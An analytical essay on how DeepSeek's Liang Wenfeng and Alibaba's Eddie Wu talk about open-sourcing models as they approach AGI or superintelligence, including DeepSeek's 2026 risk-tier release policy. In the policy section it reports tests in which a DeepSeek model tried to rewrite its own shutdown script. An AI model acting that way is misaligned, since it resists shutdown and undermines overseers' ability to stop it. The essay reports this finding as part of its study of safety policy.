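# Chinese AI leaders' public statements on open-sourcing AGI or superintelligence

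## Who is speaking, and what "open" and "superintelligence" mean here

Several Chinese companies that build large AI models let anyone download them, and some of their leaders have said they plan to continue as the models approach or pass human ability. The best known are Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba. If they follow through and nobody stops them, some of the most powerful software in existence will be free to anyone with the computers to run it.

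Chinese companies already release open models on a large scale. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its release set off a fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that was the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models that outsiders had built on Qwen.

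### Open weights, closed models and open source

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. If the developer publishes these numbers, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change it. A closed model stays on the developer's machines, and outsiders use it through an app or an API, a paid connection for their own software.

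Full open source also requires the training data and training code, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. Hardly anyone releases all of this. The four Chinese model families that Meinhardt and colleagues profile came with weights, architecture and code, but not the training data. When Chinese executives call an AI model *kaiyuan* (开源), literally "open source", they usually mean that it has open weights. A related word, *kaifang* (开放), can mean open in almost any sense, and Chinese companies routinely call the website where they sell API access an "open platform". So a leader who promises "open" AI may not be promising to release weights.

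The word "open" also leaves unclear which models a company will release, and when. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI began selling access to its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted its promise to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them on that date, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day, so the model was closed for its first twelve days on sale. Another company could wait a year, or publish its small models but not its flagship, and still describe itself as open source.

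*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why publishing a model's weights is permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are out, people keep copies on private machines that nobody monitors, pass them on, and remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's weights from Hugging Face and tested them on its own cloud servers. It did not use the company's service, so the company could not have shut that copy down.

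The licence, by contrast, is a legal permission that applies to one particular release. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later the company released R1 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. Moonshot added a condition to Kimi K2's licence requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Meinhardt and colleagues see a general move towards freer terms, but a company can tighten its terms just as quickly for its next model, or not release that model at all. People who downloaded R1 can keep it, but this gives them no right to DeepSeek's later models.

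### AGI, superintelligence and automated AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary considerably. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, and Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* repeats that definition. The congressional commission's 2024 definition is much stricter, requiring systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

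The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Luong points out that in Chinese documents it refers to broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence, and is linked to aims such as higher factory productivity. An apparent call for AGI in an official text may therefore be a call for something much more modest. Liang's usage is closer to the American one. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the newspaper National Business Daily, summarises a leaked account of his meeting with investors in May 2026. In that account, he uses the English letters "AGI" and describes a model that can do almost everything people can do.

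Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Alibaba's name for it is artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

On most accounts, automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and improve the next AI systems, comes between the two. It is also called self-iteration or recursive self-improvement. Liang puts it one step after continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its training ends. He expects that a model with that ability could develop its own next version. Outsiders cannot easily measure how near this is. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the models could not yet take over that work. But Epoch studies AI systems and does not build frontier ones, so its result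 is only indirect evidence about the work inside a leading lab.

Openness starts to matter in a different way at this stage. Today a download gives the user a tool, but the people who know how to make a better one still work for the developer. If the model can do AI research, whoever downloads it can also use it to build its successor, without the original developer's safeguards or consent. They would still need enormous numbers of chips for training. In the leaked account, Liang blames the gap between Chinese and American models mainly on computing resources and hardly at all on talent. If that is right, releasing such a model openly would most help those who already own the most chips, many of whom are American.

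### The companies

Eight companies do most of the talking, or are conspicuous for staying out of it.

| Company (models) | Leader | Owner type | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Private; outside investors since 2026 | API fees, topped up by investors' money |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Listed group | Online retail, then cloud computing |
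| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Yang Zhilin, co-founder | Private startup | API fees and subscriptions |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Tang Jie, co-founder; Zhang Peng, chief executive | Listed; university spin-off with state investors | Deployments for businesses and public bodies, API fees |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | Listed startup | Consumer apps and API fees |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Liang Rubo, chief executive | Private group | Advertising on its video apps |
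| Baidu (Ernie) | Robin Li, co-founder | Listed group | Search advertising and cloud services |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Pony Ma, co-founder | Listed group | Games, advertising and payments |

These developers are financially linked, although the table lists them in separate rows. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek until its first outside funding round in 2026, which raised 50 billion yuan. Liang supplied 40% of that himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) lists Tencent and a national AI industry fund among the other investors. Tencent and Alibaba have also both invested in their smaller rivals Moonshot and Z.ai. The Chinese state has a financial stake in at least two of these developers.

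A company's income affects what it risks by giving a model away. Alibaba can hope that firms which adopt Qwen will rent its cloud to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no cloud business when Meinhardt and colleagues compared them in late 2025. By July 2026, investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so they are plainly paying for its potential.

### How firm a statement is

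For any of these statements, how sure one can be that the leader said it needs to be judged separately from how much it would commit the company to.

An on-record interview is the best evidence of a leader's views, because a journalist has published his answers under his name and had the chance to press him on the vague ones. The wording of a prepared keynote is just as certain, but the speaker chooses the subject and nobody gets to ask what he means by "open". A company post, such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, ranks below both. It gives the company's position, often not any particular person's, and is most reliable on near-term, checkable matters like a release date.

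The last source, a leaked and unconfirmed transcript, is also the fullest record of Liang's recent views. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), on the business news site Huxiu, printed the text with a warning that it came from a circulating PDF, that software had transcribed the audio and an AI had tidied the result, and that the text did not separate one speaker from another. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had not heard the recording. 李 and 温 did get an institution that had invested in DeepSeek to vouch for the contents, but DeepSeek did not answer their questions. The gist is probably authentic. Individual words and numbers deserve less trust, which matters because a promise depends on its exact wording. None of this shows whether Liang was sincere. He may have been franker in private than he would be on a stage, but he was talking to people whose money he was raising.

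As for how much a statement commits the company to, there are four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Praise of openness. Liang's remark that open source is "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" binds him to nothing.
2. Description of present practice. In 林's account, Liang told investors that the models DeepSeek publishes are identical to the ones it runs itself. Outsiders can try to check that, but it leaves next year open.
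3. Stated intention for future models. The same article has DeepSeek assuring prospective investors that it will continue to open-source. The assurance has no end date, and no level of ability at which it would lapse or still hold.
4. Explicit promise covering AGI. Here the leader would have to say that the company will publish the weights of a model at or beyond AGI. Any "if" or "as long as" weakens it.

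Readers easily mistake a statement at one of the lower levels for one at the top level. A leader who says in one speech that his company is open source and that its goal is AGI has described a practice and an ambition, but he has not promised to open-source AGI.

### How far behind Chinese open models are

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index that combines many tests on one scale. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

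The lag grows by a day each day until a company releases a better open model, and then it drops. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and has been growing since. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Other tests show wider gaps. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, and it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Differences between the tests may explain part of this. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's own unpublished software test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched the cybersecurity performance closed models had reached half a year earlier.

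The gap also varies by skill. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that human judges rated Kimi K3 above every other tested model at building web pages, but that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models came close to 90%. This unevenness helps explain why informed people disagreed so widely about the model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months is a fair figure for general ability, and I expect a longer lag on the hardest work.

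These figures all compare publicly available models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller. The figures do show that Chinese companies have so far published models no more capable overall than ones a closed competitor was already selling, so no Chinese leader has yet had to decide whether to give away the world's most capable model.

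## Liang Wenfeng on keeping DeepSeek's models open

Liang rarely speaks in public, and nearly all his known remarks on keeping DeepSeek's models open come from two conversations. He ruled out going closed in an on-the-record interview in July 2024, and in May 2026 he privately told investors that even the company's strongest model would probably be open. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could keep some of its most capable models closed.

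### The 2024 interview

The interviewer, Yu Lili, worked for Waves (暗涌, Anyong), an offshoot of the business news site 36Kr. DeepSeek was then little known outside the field, although its V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies that May. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview into English in *Deepseek*. Yu pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started out open source and later moved to closed source, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied. He added that it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

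This is Liang's firmest known statement on the subject. He hedged his answer to Yu's next question, saying he had no plans to raise money "in the short term", and less than two years later he was raising 50 billion yuan. He could have hedged on openness in the same way but did not. Still, his reply on openness is only a stated intention for future models, the third of the four levels described earlier. Neither Yu nor Liang mentioned AGI in that exchange, although Liang called it DeepSeek's destination elsewhere in the interview.

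He had given most of his reasons a little earlier, when Yu asked how a company protects itself from competitors if it gives its inventions away. Her example was multi-head latent attention, a design in V2 that let a model run with 5% to 13% of the usual memory. DeepSeek had published it, so anyone could copy it. Liang said that when a technology is changing this fast, a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI had not managed to stop others from catching up. DeepSeek would still have a team that had learned how to innovate. He also thought that copying takes time and money even when there are no secrets, a point he emphasized much more in 2026.

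Liang also thought openness helped DeepSeek recruit. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work, and the respect DeepSeek earned attracted more of them. He was making this point when he described open source as more cultural than commercial.

The ecosystem argument was about China as a whole. Liang believed that Nvidia owed its lead to an entire Western technical community that could see which technologies were coming next, and that Chinese chip projects struggled because the people working on them heard about these technologies second-hand. If DeepSeek worked at the frontier and shared the results, Chinese companies could build products on its models, and DeepSeek could stick to research. The word "first" in his reply fits this plan but leaves open what would happen once the ecosystem existed, which Yu did not ask.

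A company with hardly any business to lose risks very little by publishing its models. By 2026 DeepSeek had paying customers and was taking outside investors' money, so Liang had to argue for keeping its models open again, this time to investors who wanted a return.

### The leaked transcript

The investors met Liang online on 20 May 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Low profile, high AI ambition* that the unconfirmed, machine-made transcript of their nearly four-hour discussion went viral on Chinese social media in July.

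Some details suggest that the leak is genuine. Before the questions begin, the host asks everyone not to share screen recordings or sensitive figures, such as the number of chips DeepSeek has. After the leak, Liang was reportedly so angry that he paused a new funding round and put off plans to list the company's shares, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If so, the pause was short, as by October investors had offered 100 billion yuan and the company was again preparing to list, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*.

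The wording is less reliable. An investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS". The Low Down explains "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but the speakers more likely said Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, since they talk about them as levels to reach and another investor asks about matching "O4.7".

The copies also differ from one another. In the one that 虎嗅网 published, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" (不开源) as a concession to other people, while in another, which labels the speakers, he describes "open-sourcing" (开源) that way. Only the second version fits the rest of the passage. The stray 不 ("not") in the first reverses what he appears to say about openness.

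### "Our strongest model will probably be open source too"

Liang told the investors that he would say more about open source because many of the questions sent in beforehand had been about it. He first said he thought DeepSeek would open-source its models. Most of the later reporting relies on the next sentence in the labelled copy: 我们最强的模型可能也是会开源的, or "our strongest model will probably be open source too". His reason was that he could not see any benefit in being closed, or at least no certain one.

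The word 可能 (*keneng*) can mean anything from "might" to "probably". Liang uses it constantly, even about matters on which he has already been definite. A few minutes after describing ten-month payback as DeepSeek's standard for prices, he says that he would 可能 charge on that basis. In this sentence, however, he says without it that DeepSeek will open-source and adds it only for the strongest model, so he does seem less confident about open-sourcing that model. "Probably" is still a better translation than "might", because the reason he gives supports only openness.

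News outlets reported this with different degrees of certainty. Reuters, citing a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, wrote that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters story, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), with "likely" in the headline and "may" in the line beneath it. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's page omitted the hedge and added the word "future". It said that DeepSeek's future strongest models will also be open, which on its own reads as a firm promise about models that do not yet exist.

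Liang's own sentence does not include the word "future", and Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so "our strongest model" could mean the one DeepSeek had at the time or whichever model is its strongest in any given year. He soon made it clear that he was thinking beyond the current model, saying that openness could last in the long run under the company's vision and that this was what DeepSeek intended. The 2026 statement, like the 2024 one, therefore expresses an intention for future models, but it is hedged on the most important point.

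### Restraint

Liang's argument to the investors was mostly about how much of the AI business any company can expect to keep. He said an ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year and could lose most of that by giving its product away. But AI might become 10% of the world's economy, he said, and nobody could keep something that large to themselves because too many others would find ways to stop them.

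He then described companies competing by settling for a smaller share of world output. A company that aims for 5% loses to one content with 1%, which loses to one that wants 0.1%, and this stops only when the share is too small to sustain a company. He said OpenAI once thought it could monopolise AI and now has to deal with challengers who want less.

Taken alone, this is an argument for low prices, since a company could keep its weights secret, charge very little and still win Liang's race. He links it to openness by saying that a company needs a way to limit its own gains. Publishing the weights can do that because it lets others undercut any developer that becomes greedy. It works as a commitment device, making a promise hard or impossible to break later, but it covers only the models a company has already released.

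Liang calls the whole approach "restraint" (克制) and believes it improves DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. When a surge of users arrived in early 2025, the company looked after them but did not try to build the next super-app. He compared such opportunities to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come. Because DeepSeek attempts less, its researchers hardly need to work overtime. Giving things away also pleases the staff and helps hold them together.

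Liang said that DeepSeek has one core interest, perhaps only one, which is to keep its team stable, and that it could do without everything else. Taken literally, "everything else" includes openness. But he also said that the company's vision requires open source and that he could not organise people without that vision, so closing the models might destabilise the team. How strongly this concern protects openness depends on why people stay. He told the same investors that the share options from the funding round had already greatly reduced the risk of people leaving.

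Liang could not think of anything ByteDance had gained by keeping its models closed. A company that downloads DeepSeek's model still has to run it well and cheaply, and he thought few would manage both. Tencent was the obvious threat because it could put the model in its own apps and take DeepSeek's users. He said he had not seen this happen in a year of publishing the same models that DeepSeek's chatbot used. He was even willing to help direct competitors, including Alibaba and Moonshot, reproduce DeepSeek's results.

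### The ten-month rule

Liang said that openness does not harm DeepSeek's paid service as long as the company is satisfied with about six times its costs.

The figure comes from how he sets prices. DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of a batch of servers in ten months, which he considers a reasonable profit. He would write off Nvidia cards over five years, so the servers would bring in six times their cost over their lifetime (60 months ÷ 10 months). Liang calls this six times profit, although strictly it is five times after subtracting the cost of the servers. Huawei's chips age faster, and he would give them three years at most, so the same pricing would bring in no more than 3.6 times their cost (36 ÷ 10).

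This rough calculation ignores the cost of research and assumes that a server earns as much in its fifth year as in its first, but it agrees with an earlier figure. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek reported a 545% profit margin on R1's API in February 2025, which would put revenue at about 6.5 times cost.

The table shows how much another company would earn over five years for every yuan it spends if it downloaded the model, ran it less efficiently than DeepSeek and charged the same price. Liang himself gave the price of 100 times cost as an example of greed.

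| Operator's cost (DeepSeek = 1) | Income per yuan if DeepSeek charges 6 times its cost | Income per yuan if DeepSeek charges 100 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DeepSeek itself) | 6 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 33 |
| 6 | 1 (breaks even) | 17 |
| 20 | 0.3 (loses money) | 5 |

An operator whose costs are 20 times DeepSeek's cannot survive at the low price, but at the high price it earns five times what it spends, so it could undercut DeepSeek and still do well. Liang accepts that open source would get in the way in that case.

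The table also weakens his claim that outsiders cannot make money at DeepSeek's current price. That would require their costs to be at least six times DeepSeek's, but he put Alibaba's and Tencent's at only "several times" DeepSeek's. If "several" means three, their revenue from running his models could be twice their costs.

Liang's case for openness depends on DeepSeek continuing to charge much less than it could. He told the investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue, so the company is already giving up money on purpose. His standard for a restrained price can also change. In 2024 he said that V2's price left a small margin above cost, but in 2026 he called six times cost reasonable. When somebody at the meeting typed that ten-month payback was too profitable, he agreed that there was room to cut and said he expected the price to fall eventually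 to four or three times cost. He did not say what he would charge for AGI.

### The ladder to AGI

When he had finished with open source, Liang moved on to the company's long-term vision, which is AGI. He described the way there as a ladder on which every rung rests on the one below:

1. **Chain of thought**, the rung for 2025. The model works through a problem in steps before it answers. This took AI past the best humans at competition mathematics, he said, and then stopped short of AGI.
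2. **Agents**, the rung for 2026. The model carries out longer tasks on its own. He expects this to run out too, before it can replace an employee.
3. **Continual learning.** The model keeps learning on the job.
4. **Self-iteration.** The model develops its own next version.
5. **Embodiment.** AI gets a body and can do housework or look after the elderly.

Liang explained the third rung with an office example. An employee who has spent a couple of months getting used to the company knows who Xiao Wang is when told to fetch him, but an AI needs to be told who he is, what his job is and where to find him. Liang thought that current models already do better than people when given complete context and instructions, but that nobody can supply all that context every time. A model that could spend two months learning the job, as a new employee does, could replace people.

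Liang admitted that nobody had found a method that works. DeepSeek had many promising ideas, but none had worked. He also declined to treat the problem as an ordinary project with a budget. Researchers think about it in their own time, and he compared the process to a lucky dip.

Liang first used the word "singularity" when discussing self-iteration, then took it back. He expects a long, gradual change with no critical point, though not at a steady pace, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He puts robots last because by then the model can do most of the work of developing them.

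Liang said a new model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, and only then to everyone else, because a model that helps its own developers lets them build the next version sooner. He thought this was the fastest route to AGI. When an investor asked what he would want from an AGI without a body, he said it should help him build the next version of the model. DeepSeek was already using its models in this way.

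Liang discusses openness in terms of customers, competitors and costs, and treats a model as something that people pay to use. On the fourth rung, however, a model's main value is in making its successor. Liang does not say whether DeepSeek would publish such a model, or how long it might use one privately first, and no investor asks him.

ChinaTalk thought Liang seemed to assume, without saying so, that future AI systems would be open, including AGI. This is a fair reading of his tone, since he had said that the vision requires open source, and the vision is AGI. But he did not promise to keep AGI open, so he could change his mind later without breaking his word. ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. When Liang said he could see no benefit in being closed, he was thinking about business and had not considered the reason other developers most often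 give for withholding a model, that it could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### What DeepSeek has said since July 2026

Since the leak, DeepSeek and its staff have made new statements, but Liang has not. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, two weeks after the company open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for its own customers. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*, Gao says that DeepSeek is competing against time, not other developers, and that a company that discovers a cheaper way to train or a better model design should make it public at once. Gao also says that the benefits of AGI will reach everyone, whoever builds it: "When AGI arrives, you won't care which firm develops it."

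Gao goes further than Liang in one respect, since these remarks are explicitly about the path to AGI. But they concern methods, not whether DeepSeek would publish the weights of an AGI once it had one. The DeepInfer release also affects Liang's argument, which depends on other companies having much higher costs than DeepSeek, because it gives them some of the software that keeps DeepSeek's own costs down. Liang told the investors both that he wanted to help these companies and that they would run it badly, so either he was sincere about the first or he is still confident of the second.

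On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, setting out for the first time conditions under which it would not release a model's weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the document opens by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights. It then requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model could be approved for online use but not for release of its weights.

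DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that customers can use. It will do this separately for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
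| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis confirms a recorded margin of safety; committee approval |

*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Chinese wording under which DeepSeek must not publish at L3 by default. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

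The testers have to switch off the filters that protect DeepSeek's online service, because downloaded models do not include them. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Liang has said that the published models are the same as the ones DeepSeek runs. That may be true of the weights, but people who download them get a less restrained system.

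The policy also covers self-improvement, the stage Liang had passed over. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. A DeepSeek model that matched the best available closed models at improving itself would fall into L3, and the company would have to keep the weights private unless it could show that the margin of safety was large enough. This is still compatible with Liang's "probably", but he had assumed openness unless someone could show him a benefit in closing, whereas the policy requires DeepSeek to justify releasing such a model.

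However, the tiers compare a model with its competitors, not with a fixed level of danger. If American companies were already selling access to a model that was better at improving itself, the same DeepSeek model would count as L2. If Moonshot had published a better one, DeepSeek's would count as L1 and could be released after the standard checks. The requirements are therefore strictest if DeepSeek is the first to reach a given capability, and they loosen as other companies release better models.

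DeepSeek also decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as legal, product and safety, and consults outside experts only when it sees a need, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves once safety conflicts with commercial interest. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek does, because it has promised to explain each release in the model's documentation but not to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. If it kept a model closed because the model was valuable, it could say that the model was dangerous, and nobody outside could check.

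## Eddie Wu and Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence

Eddie Wu (吴泳铭, Wu Yongming) made his best-known statement on openness in a speech about superintelligence at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He described how AI would surpass human ability and said that Alibaba had chosen to keep its Qwen models open, but he did not say that it would publish a superintelligence. At the same conference a year later, he named recursive self-improvement as the way to reach superintelligence, and Alibaba reported a month-long trial of it.

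In 2025 Wu headed both Alibaba and its cloud division, and he talked about superintelligence more freely than most Chinese executives. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the newsletter writer afraw called him China's first "ASI evangelist" and wrote that people in Chinese AI mostly use AGI as a buzzword without believing in it.

### AGI as the starting point

Wu divided the road to superintelligence into three stages, according to the full English text of the speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025):

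1. **Emergence of intelligence**, in which AI learns from humans. The internet turned nearly all human knowledge into digital text. Models trained on it learned to converse and to reason in several steps, and Wu pointed to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
2. **Autonomous action**, in which AI assists humans. A person sets a goal, and the model breaks it into steps and uses software tools to carry them out. Wu thought the world had reached this stage in 2025. Further progress depended on coding, he said, because a model that writes and tests its own software could in theory work like a whole engineering team.
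3. **Self-iteration**, in which AI surpasses humans.

The third stage requires raw data and self-learning. Today's models learn mostly from what people have written down, which Wu considers second-hand knowledge. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's product. An AI with only customer surveys would have little information to use, but one with all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car than a human team.

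Wu used "self-learning" to mean that models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their supply of training data and upgrade their architecture. Each interaction with the world would slightly adjust a model's parameters, and countless such cycles would produce an early form of ASI.

AGI, which Wu defined as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, comes before all this. He considered it inevitable and called it "a new beginning". He said it would free people from 80% of routine work, while ASI would solve problems that people cannot, in fields from medicine to interstellar travel. Wu puts self-iteration after AGI, whereas Liang puts it on the way to AGI. Wu used "singularity" for the point at which technological progress speeds up beyond imagination. He did not promise to publish AGI, and such a promise would cover only part of his roadmap.

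### The model as operating system, the cloud as computer

The first of Wu's two conclusions for the computer industry was that large models would replace today's operating systems. He expected people to program in ordinary language and AI agents to replace most commercial software. He also expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions, because anyone who could describe a program would be able to create it.

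An operating system has to run on many kinds of machine, and Wu expected models to move onto all kinds of devices. He compared calling a model through an API today to the mainframe era, when everyone had a terminal connected to one shared computer. He thought relying on APIs was bad for privacy and long-term memory, and too slow for some uses. He favored openness because a model can spread to more devices if anyone is allowed to install it.

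Wu also concluded that the cloud would become the next computer. Agents working around the clock would need so much computing power that perhaps only five or six companies in the world could supply it. These companies would sell it as tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their models' work. Wu called tokens "the electricity of the future", and he intends Alibaba to be one of the suppliers.

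### What Wu said about openness

After describing the model as an operating system, Wu said that Alibaba had made a "strategic choice" to take the open path with Qwen. It aimed to make Qwen the "Android" of the AI era, after Google's phone operating system, which any manufacturer can use without paying for the code. He predicted that open-source models would create far more value and find far more uses than closed ones.

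Published versions of the speech differ on which period he was predicting. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying "the LLM era", the age of large language models, which has already begun, while GMT8 Press' *Alibaba CEO Wu Yongming* (2025) has "the ASI era". The Geopolitechs version is probably right, because it gives the passage within the complete speech, whereas GMT8 Press printed a few sentences on the day and misspelled Qwen's Chinese name. If so, the version that sounds most like a commitment about superintelligence comes from a reporting or translation error.

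Even the "ASI era" version would only be a forecast of which models will be worth more, not a promise to release any. Wu could believe that open models will win overall and still keep Alibaba's best one closed.

Wu came closer to a promise in a statement that Alibaba (2025) published with its summary of the conference: "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen". Like Liang's 2024 answer, this is a stated intention for future models, but it is looser because Qwen is a whole family of models. Alibaba had by then released more than 300 of them, in different sizes and kinds, and it could keep this commitment by publishing only small ones. Qwen3-Max, the flagship it launched that day, was available only through Alibaba's own services.

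Wu said in the keynote that future models would run on all computing devices and be able to update their parameters and self-iterate. This suggests that ordinary users might have self-improving models on their own devices, but Wu did not say whether those models would be open or closed. Alibaba would not have to release them, since a company can install a closed model on a phone or a car without publishing its weights.

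### Free models and a paid cloud

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies* described keeping Qwen open as one half of a two-track strategy. The tracks support each other commercially. A business that builds a product on a free Qwen model still needs computers to run it, which Alibaba rents out, and it needs more computing as the product succeeds. Alibaba also sells Model Studio, a platform for adapting Qwen and building agents with it, to customers who would rather pay Alibaba to manage the model than download it and manage it themselves.

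By September 2025, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen and Wan models more than 600 million times, and over a million companies and individuals were using Qwen through Model Studio. These figures don't show how many users went from downloading the free models to using the platform, and many downloads are repeats by the same developers.

Most of the money Alibaba has at stake is now in infrastructure. *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), by the column 版面之外, reports revenue of 48.4 billion yuan for the company's cloud and chip business in the quarter to June 2026, up 45% on the year before. Capital spending across Alibaba in the same quarter was 67.7 billion yuan, up 75%. If customers do not bring enough work to fill the new data centres, Alibaba will be left with expensive machines that lose value every year. A popular free model is one way to create that work.

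Wu has a more ordinary commercial reason for openness than Liang does, because Alibaba can let others run Qwen and still profit if they rent its servers.

However, users can run Alibaba's open-weight models just as well on Amazon's or Tencent's cloud, and Alibaba earns nothing when they do. The strategy makes money only if enough users of the free models choose Alibaba's cloud, perhaps because it runs them more cheaply or supports them better.

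Free models are also less useful for attracting customers when Alibaba has no spare computers to rent them. In September 2026 Wu said that demand far exceeded supply and that shortages of data-centre equipment were limiting Alibaba Cloud's growth, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). Wu plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, so he may need the extra customers later. But the cloud business's case for open models depends on how much capacity Alibaba has to sell, which can change from year to year.

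### What Google kept closed

Wu's comparison with Android may reveal more than he intended, because Google makes only some of its Android software open. It publishes Android's basic code under a licence that lets any phone maker use and change it, but it doesn't publish the code for the Play Store, Google Maps or Play Services. Many apps rely on Play Services for functions such as notifications and location. Phone makers need a contract with Google to include any of these three products.

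The contracts gave Google a lot of control over a supposedly open system. In 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion, partly for requiring manufacturers that wanted the Play Store to install Google's search app and browser. In 2019 American trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying the closed parts of the system for Huawei's new phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but without the closed parts its phone sales outside China collapsed.

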